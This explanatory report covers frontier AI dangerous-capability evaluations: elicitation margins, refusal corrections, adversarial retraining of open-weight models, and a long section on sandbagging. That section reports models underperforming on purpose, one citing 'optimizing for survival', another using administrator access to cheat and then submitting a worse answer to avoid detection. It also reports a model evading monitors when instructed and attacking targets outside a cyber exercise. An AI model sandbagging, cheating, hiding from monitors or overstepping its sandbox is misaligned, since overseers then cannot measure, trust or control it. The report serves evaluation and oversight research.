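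| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 14.4 points | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 14.2 points | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The usual token budget for that benchmark has grown tenfold since 2024, when its makers allowed about 100,000 tokens.

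Computing time matters in software engineering. The gains there are tiny because testers already allow a lot of it. The British AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within a small token budget.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. In cybersecurity, an attacker often gets this feedback without extra effort. McFadyen and colleagues also credited a model with its best answer even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one, which overstates the model's ability if the user can't tell which answer is better.

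For exclusions, the most important results come from cybersecurity. Until recently, testers there could safely stop early, because older models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing and mostly wasted any extra budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that this had changed with models from about November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. These models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

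By July, AISI had worked out how the token budget affects a common measure of ability, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For the best models on its cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the human time, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Most safety frameworks also focus on long, multi-stage operations, so a test with a small token budget gives the weakest support for excluding the hazards that concern them most.

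AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress over time, because without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. That is a good reason to cap a test that compares models, but not one used to decide that a model is below a threshold. A reader who finds a capped score in a system card should check which purpose the score serves. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

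Extra spending doesn't always help, even within cybersecurity. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on an offensive benchmark rose with the budget, but more expensive runs brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark.

Refusals also lower scores, because a model gets no marks for a question it declines, even if it could have answered correctly. On one test of laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse than related models. OpenAI traced the lower score to the model declining 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

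Testers also usually evaluate a model as it is, whereas an attacker may train it further. In August 2025 OpenAI measured the effect of further training on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the model had scored zero because it refused every question, and after retraining it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity the improvement was within the margin of error. OpenAI attributes most of the biology gain to removing refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser. On the cybersecurity tests, the model had never refused to begin with, and browsing was seldom useful.

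### Correcting for refusals

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the 80% mark. The test has 60 questions, so Astra declined about 16 and got about 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. If it would have done equally well on the questions it declined, its true score is also about 86%, and the adjustment correctly put it above the mark. On the other three tests for the High threshold, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 points and did not change whether Astra passed.

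Under this method, a model that refused every question would score 100%, and the testers would learn nothing about its ability. When models refuse often, the adjusted score can also jump from one model to the next even though ability has barely changed. OpenAI gives this explanation for most of the largest jumps in Astra's reported biology scores. The adjustment also doesn't correct for weak tools or a small budget, so it gives an upper bound only on the effect of refusals.

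A helpful-only model, trained without refusals, avoids the guesswork, but the training that makes it helpful can also change its abilities. Astra's helpful-only version did a little better than the normal one at predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which cells (0.45 against 0.42) and a little worse at predicting the effects of mutations on a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI used the better result each time, a sensible precaution.

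Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so no earlier version without refusals exists and the developer has to make one specially. They also found that companies used vague labels. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused, and Meta described some cyber tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails" although the model still refused some requests. Publishing the refusal rate would fix this with little effort.

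The main proposal of *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) is that companies test each model both before and after adding safeguards. The paper also gives a small demonstration. Without access to models that lacked safeguards, it estimated knowledge using chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly.

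These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Someone who saw only the refusal rates would have judged o1 and Gemini similar, although o1 would be more dangerous if a user got around its refusals or a thief took its weights. An argument that a model lacks a capability must rest on tests run before safeguards are added. Tests run with safeguards matter when the developer admits that the model is capable and relies on refusals to contain it. They are also useful for a weak model, since a company that finds gaps in its safeguards early can fix them before it builds a stronger one.

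### How large a margin

Suppose again that a developer has an imaginary model called Heron, and that it treats 50% on a cyber test as the threshold for danger. Heron scores 42%, so the developer rules the danger out. But if better elicitation is known to add 10 points, a determined user could get 52%, and the developer's conclusion doesn't hold. To rule the danger out, the developer needs the measured score plus the elicitation gap to be below the threshold, so Heron would have to score below 40%.

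The developer could have found the 10 points in its own data. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising when a test ends by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose Heron had reached 39% at half the budget. The last doubling would then have added 3 points, and since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, the score would have been rising by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 point on this measure weak. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined exceeded that threshold at 50 million tokens.

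Testers often avoid the problem by raising the budget until the score levels off. METR (2026) notes that this gives no clear answer if the score keeps rising. Another measure it describes, the spending needed to reach a target score, suits exclusions well. Heron is 8 points short of the threshold. At 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, reaching it would take 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times the original budget. If a run costs $10, as it did on average for AISI at 50 million tokens, an attacker would need about $63. The curve might flatten before then, but at that price the developer has little excuse for not running the larger test.

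Real elicitation gaps are less exact than 10 points. If the developer knows only that better methods add between 4 and 16 points, Heron must score below 34% before the developer can rule out the danger. A margin taken from an older model will probably be too small, because newer models make better use of extra computing. Even a very low score may not rule out the danger. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, an increase that a 10-point margin would not cover.

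The Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for techniques not yet invented, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. Users often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can retest it and add safeguards if the conclusion no longer holds.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), and people may learn that one has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. A claim that such a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to hold for every version that a capable attacker could make from it.

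OpenAI tried to test a claim of this kind before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept a harder, professional set for the final test.

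OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had placed below its High threshold. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on the capture-the-flag exercises, and neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. None of the other elicitation methods OpenAI tried in cybersecurity added more than four points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges.

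According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. Few exclusions are supported by this much work. OpenAI simulated a strong attacker, published where the retraining succeeded and failed, and tested the retrained version that people would worry about rather than the one it planned to release.

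The weakest part is the comparison with o3. OpenAI had described o3 itself as close to the threshold in biology, so a model about level with it has little margin. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They left AI self-improvement out of the retraining altogether because they judged that the model was not close to High and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. That may well be right, but the study was meant to test such exclusions, and this one has much less evidence behind it than the other two.

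OpenAI's second reason for the release was that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The comparison was cautious because OpenAI retrained only its own model, which probably made the others look weaker than they are. But this argument concerns how much the release adds to existing danger, and it could be sound even if gpt-oss were dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognize that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models past the High threshold without any developer making a large step.

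The study could also only test gpt-oss with tools and training methods that existed in August 2025. People can still download the model and combine it with newer ones, so the original exclusion becomes less reliable over time, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if the exclusion no longer holds.

In November 2026 the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI proposed general rules for releasing open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it through retraining. It also recommends treating the model as over a threshold at a lower level of ability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with resources like a developer's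 own. These groups can't be assessed separately when the weights are open, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer therefore can't assume that novices will get only what they could extract by themselves.

Tse and colleagues prefer staged release when the risk is uncertain. Z.AI staged the release of its model GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to discover that an exclusion was wrong while it can still respond.

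They also consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never had. But when OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss, the model did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a similar model trained without the reduction. Halving the material is much milder than removing it, so this result may be compatible with their view. Even a thoroughly filtered model can use dangerous information that it gets later, for example through a search tool.

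### Whose ability a test should measure

Developers can reasonably object that maximal elicitation measures what a model can do for very few users, since hardly anyone will spend millions of dollars on retraining or write a custom harness. If a model is dangerous only when used by someone with that much money and skill, who may have other ways to do harm, then safeguards imposed on everybody would be a large burden and prevent little harm.

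The usual reply, as in the template by Goemans and colleagues, is that the right amount of effort depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum would also have testers consider the attacker's alternatives. The 367 tries that gpt-oss would need could support an exclusion for an intruder on a live network, but not for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code, who might well make that many, as Wallace and colleagues point out.

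This reply concedes only a limited point to developers. Much of what sounds like extreme effort is cheap, as AISI's $10 runs show, and it will become cheaper as the price of computing falls. In some cases the ordinary test is the unrealistic one. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that people scored about twice as high as the best AI agent on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, but had four times as long to work. Current models could probably make good use of the extra time.

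McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a model's scores at every level of computing effort tested. The scores at the low end show what a casual user could do, and those at the high end show what a well-funded group could do. Readers who disagree with the developer about the likely attacker can then check the score for the attacker they expect.

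## Deliberate underperformance on tests

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score by accident, but a model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define it as a model concealing its true capabilities, without specifying who decided on the concealment.

Anthropic worries that a model might recognize a pre-release test and deliberately fail it, because a high score would bring scrutiny or safeguards that limit what the model can do. A developer could also tell or train its model to fail certain tests to avoid the cost of safeguards. It could even train the model this way by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only teach the model to stop showing it. The developer would then report a low score in good faith, but someone who retrained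 the model might recover the knowledge.

A model that openly refuses a question or gives up on a long task isn't sandbagging, though its score also drops. Testers can see what happened and correct for it. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.3-Codex stopped partway through one of Irregular's cyber challenges, often because it had given up or asked for a hint, the testers resumed the run. They can't correct for a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake in this way.

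### Why more testing does not help

Poor tools and small token budgets lower scores on harmless tests as well as on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer can estimate the loss on the harmless tests and allow a margin for it. Sandbagging may lower only the scores that would trigger safeguards. A model could do well at programming and ordinary chemistry but badly on questions about pathogens, and the developer could not detect the problem from its other results. The developer also cannot estimate a margin from experience, because the model, or whoever trained it, controls the size of the shortfall.

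Repeating the test doesn't help either. An upper bound calculated from a run of failures is valid only if the model was trying to succeed, so six thousand failures by a model that is deliberately underperforming set no upper bound on what it can do.

Even a small chance of sandbagging therefore limits how much a developer can learn from a test. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would sandbag undetected 10% of the time, and the test catches every model that tries. If the probability that the model has the ability is 30% before the test, Bayes' rule puts it at about 4% after the model fails. Better tools and more computing time cannot lower that figure, so the developer has to make sandbagging less likely to succeed.

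### Recovering hidden abilities

Researchers began to study this by building models that sandbag. Taylor and colleagues build on 2024 work in which Greenblatt and colleagues used "password-locked" models, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. Because the experimenters know the password, they can measure the model's real ability and check whether another method brings it out. Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in 2025. Training on a few correct examples usually recovered the hidden ability.

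Those studies mostly examined whether testers could unlock a model they already knew to be locked. A reviewer doesn't know whether a model that scores poorly is sandbagging or just weak, and fewer researchers had studied how to tell the two apart without wrongly flagging models that aren't sandbagging.

### The auditing game

AISI studied that question with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, and published the results in December 2025. The study was a contest between two teams of three or four people.

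The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Some models were password-locked, and to count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test when given its password. The others were harmless and were not allowed to score more than five points below the models they were made from. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, to see whether the other side would mistake them for signs of sandbagging.

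The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. It could compare each one only with a small Llama model that it knew to be honest. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, capture-the-flag exercises and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each harmless model was. A referee also had to find its evidence clear enough.

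In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other, and had no false positives. The real game was much harder. The team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
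|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the small Llama model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, which its report called "the only model that should be deployed". Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. The team's correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger, was partly luck. It was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning score, which was genuine, and less sure about the capture-the-flag exercises, where Oak was holding back. With training, the team judged Cedar and Maple correctly,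 but it cleared Oak and still accused two of the three harmless models.

These error rates come from one blue team that saw only ten models, including those in the practice round, so they aren't general rates. The team also probably overstated its confidence, because the scoring rules rewarded it.

A reviewer who expects a capable model can see evidence of sandbagging in almost any result. In the most embarrassing case, the blue team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was the same model the team used as its honest reference, with some extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected the unknown models to be stronger than the reference, so when Yew wasn't, they took its poor performance to be deliberate. An automated reader of transcripts made a similar mistake about Baobab, treating a score of 49.9% as a possible sign that the model was aiming for 50%.

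### How the detection methods compared

The blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and on changing the prompt to see whether scores rose. Reading transcripts had helped in the practice round but led mainly to false alarms in the real game. Changing the prompt worked no better, since prompts unrelated to the task raised the scores of harmless models too, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. The team had trained these ones to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, and their readings on Cedar were clearly raised across many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and they gave no usable signal on Oak. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, so it cleared Cedar despite the probe readings, which were its best evidence.

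After the game, both teams tried other methods, knowing which models were sandbagging. One was to add random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt whatever was suppressing its performance. The best score under noise was about 9% above normal on tests where a model was sandbagging and about 4% above normal where it wasn't. The difference is probably real, but it is too small and too variable to establish that a particular model is sandbagging.

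The most effective method was to train the model on the kind of task in the test. The blue team trained the model repeatedly on a single worked solution by a stronger model, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and they rose most on the tests where it had been holding back most. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's capture-the-flag exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak gained about 35 points.

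Training is an imperfect way to identify sandbaggers because harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks.

### Why AISI recommends training anyway

A developer trying to rule out a danger needs a score that reflects what its model can do, but doesn't need to know whether the model is sandbagging. If training raises the score, the new result is more accurate, whether the model was hiding the ability or the earlier test was too weak to show it. A 10-point increase in an honest model's score could lead to a false accusation of sandbagging in the auditing game, but for this purpose it is just a better measurement. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing possible sandbagging, which is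 easier than detecting it. They still want better detection, because people need to know whether models are really sandbagging.

The training examples have to come from the same kind of task as the test. Training on science questions raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. But Oak held back on only one kind of task, and training it on other kinds didn't improve its performance on that one. A developer that relies on low virology scores would need to train the model on virology problems. Showing that the model responds normally to training in mathematics wouldn't be enough.

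Training a model to stop refusing didn't reveal its hidden abilities either. It brought refusals close to zero, but the sandbagging models' test scores generally fell. This is a problem for developers who treat a helpful-only version's low scores as the model's real level, because removing refusals may leave sandbagging in place. Some earlier studies did recover hidden abilities this way, but often with training examples much closer to the test.

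Training can also raise a model's score by more than the ability it was hiding. Oak's password raised scores by only 13 points on the exercises where training raised them by about 35, so most of the gain from training was not ability hidden by the lock. In tic-tac-toe, models could reach nearly 100% by memorizing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way. An inflated score errs on the safe side when a developer is deciding whether to rule out a danger, but it could also lead the developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need.

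The larger doubt is whether training would remove real sandbagging so easily. A password-locked model underperforms only because it was trained to do so when the password is missing. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist the training, or do well only when its situation looked like training. Both sandbagging models in the final game were made from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. For open-ended research, nobody may be able to write correct examples to train on.

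In one respect, the study was harder for the blue team than real life. Its sandbagging models didn't need to reason about whether to fail, so their reasoning contained no plan to find. This is still a fair model of a dishonest developer, who could train a system the same way before giving it to outside testers. The result shows that such a developer might well get past a competent team that has a few weeks to work, but it is not evidence that any company has tried.

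### Evidence from deployed models

At the start of 2026 there was little sign that models sandbagged without being told to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that models could sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

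In February, OpenAI published a finding by Apollo Research that weakens the second half of that statement. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, without being asked to, on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no goal to protect. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This is close to the behavior Anthropic worries about. However, Apollo designs its tests to provoke deception, and OpenAI describes the sandbagging as occasional without giving a rate. The sandbagging also had no effect on the High safeguards for biology, because OpenAI was already applying them as a precaution.

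Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the dangerous-capability tests themselves. For Claude Mythos Preview, it checked 1,000 transcripts: all 403 from the tests outside biology, and 597 chosen at random from biology tests of a helpful-only version of the model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the 20 with the most suspicious grades. All 20 came from tests of AI research ability.

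Most of the cases had innocent explanations, or at least explanations other than deliberate underperformance. In four, the model had found a way to cheat and accepted a lower score rather than use it. In five, it gave a good answer to a harmful request and then said it refused to take part, so the refusal didn't lower its score.

Anthropic classed one transcript as possible sandbagging. The model had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task and had built several unfairly accurate solutions, one with almost no error. It reasoned that such a low error might look suspicious, so it submitted a less accurate solution that still passed easily. Its stated aim was to avoid being caught cheating, and Anthropic says that this makes it "not a central example" of sandbagging. That seems right, but the model did choose its score based on what a human reviewer would think,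 and sandbagging requires that skill. Anthropic had not seen the pattern in similar tests of earlier models, possibly because those models found fewer ways to cheat.

For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging at all.

OpenAI instead tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag if told to. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When told to underperform, both did worse, with accuracy falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the company's monitors missed most of the deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

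OpenAI stresses that its evidence on evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. When Astra was told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it did not conceal its sandbagging on these questions. The finding is therefore about the model's ability to evade monitors, whereas Apollo's is about inclination. Even so, it weakens the auditing-game study's reassuring judgment that a model would probably need special training before its sandbagging became reliably undetectable. Nine months after that study, an instruction was enough to defeat OpenAI's monitors most of the time.

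### Knowing that it is a test

A model can't deliberately underperform only on tests unless it can recognize them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra did this in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

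The rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is. OpenAI also had Astra continue more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The figure was 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mixture of models, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

These figures are all minimums, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol and leaves more out of it. A lower rate in a future model could therefore mean that the tests had become more realistic, or only that the model had stopped writing down that it recognized them.

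A model can know it is being tested and still earn a low score honestly. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and mostly try harder. A model would almost certainly recognize a multiple-choice virology paper as a test. Awareness matters much more when the test is meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. A critical commentary, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and treats some of the behavior that OpenAI counts as better alignment as a warning sign.

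Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. A model that thinks its environment is fake may act carelessly, so testers cannot assume that awareness of a test always makes the results look better.

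### When nobody finds any sandbagging

Finding no sandbagging is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have caught it. Anthropic found no suspicious case in 597 biology transcripts. With 95% confidence, this puts the rate of sandbagging below about 0.5% if its grader catches every instance, but only below about 5% if it catches one in ten. Anthropic doesn't report how often the grader catches known examples. The transcripts also came from the helpful-only version of the model, and the training that produced that version may have changed whether it sandbags.

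OpenAI produced the kind of figure that is missing here by telling a model to sandbag and counting how often its monitors noticed. The detection rate was discouraging, but other developers could run the same test with little effort. A reviewer who reads that a company found no sandbagging should ask whether it ran such a test.

There is a good case that sandbagging is still rare and matters little. Anthropic's closest example involved a model hiding that it had cheated, Apollo's cases were occasional, and neither company has reported a model that fell below a threshold by sandbagging. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that, unless a model were much smarter, major sandbagging would be very hard to disguise across many different tests whose results can be compared with those of earlier models. The post adds that a misaligned model could still pass every evaluation with fairly simple strategies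 if training happened to produce them unnoticed. The argument from many tests is also weaker for a model like Oak, which held back on only one kind of task.

Sandbagging also matters less where a developer has already accepted that its model is dangerous. OpenAI treats Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so Astra could not have avoided the safeguards for that level by doing badly on one more cyber test. Sandbagging still matters for the hazards that OpenAI has ruled out for Astra, which are Critical-level biology and AI self-improvement. On the biology test where Astra came closest to the Critical mark, it fell 0.07 short. That gap is small beside the 16 points that Astra dropped when asked to underperform on the test of dangerous knowledge, though the two tests use different scales. Nothing suggests that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology test, and on the other three tests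 it would have had to lower its score by much more to miss the mark.

OpenAI could check for deliberate underperformance by training Astra on a few correct examples and testing it again. This is practical because all four biology tests ask for predictions with known answers. Anthropic did not do this in its tests of whether Mythos Preview could evade monitoring, so it lists the risk of sandbagging as one limit on its confidence in those tests. Outside reviewers could ask for the same check, but few have the access to run it themselves.

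## Skipping tests because a model is weaker than, or similar to, another

Many models never get the full set of tests, because the developer compares them with a model it has already assessed and concludes that they add no danger. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-6 Luna. Large developers need some way to make such comparisons, since they release more versions than anyone could study in depth, and many are smaller or cheaper relatives of a stronger model.

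A scope rule determines which models get the full tests. It may use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, which a developer knows before running any tests. It may instead use scores on general benchmarks of reasoning or programming, or the gain over the last model the developer tested in full. These are all indirect measures of danger. A rule based on them saves effort safely only if they take much less work than the full tests and the rule would rarely exempt a dangerous model.

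### Four scope rules

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, has two stages. In the first, Microsoft screens any model covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, which presume that a model poses risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. It also screens any model it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the original model's training compute. If Microsoft doesn't know the training compute of another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the fine-tuning cutoff at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

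Microsoft first screens its models with general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, planning and software engineering. It runs the screen at several points in training, again before release, and at least every six months. Only models that show "frontier capabilities" go on to the deeper assessment, which tests directly for dangerous abilities. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early signal for now, but intends to make the screen measure the dangers more directly.

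The fine-tuning cutoff is high. In the auditing game, training a model on a single worked solution raised its capture-the-flag score by about 35 points, and such training takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Microsoft reassesses a model after fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability, but only if the model has already had the deeper assessment.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models. It may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, a new public model needs its own published analysis only if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than every model for which it has already published a risk analysis. For a model used internally, the requirement applies if the model poses a significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research. This rule governs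 what Anthropic must publish, and the company may test more than that, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's earlier rule, in force from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts more efficient training methods) or after six months of improvements to a finished model. Anyone with the figures could check whether a model had reached the fourfold mark, but the new wording, "significantly more capable", allows no such check. It does, however, cover a model that became much better for reasons a compute estimate would miss.

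Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A model counts as frontier if its general abilities are near or above those of Google's other models. Versions that come mainly from the same original training run count as one model. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version only if its performance has materially improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

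To apply that second condition, staff must judge whether the danger has grown before they have run the tests that would show it. They look at the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores. Lighter versions of the danger tests are more relevant evidence than any of these, but running them is optional.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers behind the frontier, with the score thresholds left blank. A developer that adopts it can skip the full tests only while its best models score below every threshold on both general benchmarks and easy-to-run tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and have not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. Once a model fails any of these conditions, the developer runs the full tests, and it repeats them after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

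| | Evidence for skipping the full tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | General benchmark scores, with no published cutoff | Executive officers, or their delegates, approve deployment |
| Anthropic | The company's own comparison with models it has analyzed in public | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and approves risk reports together with the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Origin, size and general scores, sometimes with light danger tests | Staff, under an internal governance body that the company does not name |
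| METR (template) | Published scores below every mark | The developer, which reports its scores to an outside auditor every three to six months |

Only METR's template gives an outsider a regular role. That role grows once the full tests apply, when an internal committee and an outside organization decide together which dangers the developer has ruled out. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and the same criticism could apply to the other two companies.

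METR's template also differs in using fixed thresholds. Its example thresholds are below the best scores of early 2024, while the companies mostly compare a new model with other recent ones. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is equally dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the twentieth best. As the frontier advances, more of the models behind it will have such abilities, so being behind the frontier becomes a weaker reason for skipping tests each year. Fixed thresholds, on the other hand, become too low to be useful. Some of METR's reference scores come from GPT-4o and o1, and a developer who kept thresholds that low today would exempt hardly any models. The developer would have to choose higher ones, and the fact that current models exceed the old thresholds is not a reason to think that the new ones are safe.

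A comparison with a stronger model helps only if the stronger model was below the threshold. If the stronger model is above the threshold and the developer relies on safeguards, showing that the new model is weaker proves very little, because it may be above the threshold too.

A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at a hazardous task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for a large reasoning model and a smaller one, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The small model answered 22% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 55% for the large one, and the two were about level on capture-the-flag exercises. On OpenAI's simulated networks, however, the small model broke into one network without help in 2 of 30 tries, while the large model never succeeded. Given hints, the small model also became the first to complete a harder scenario. OpenAI thinks this was probably because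 the large model usually stopped working sooner. A rule that chose which model to test by general ability would have chosen the large one, though this would have done no harm here because neither model was near the High threshold.

### GPT-4.1

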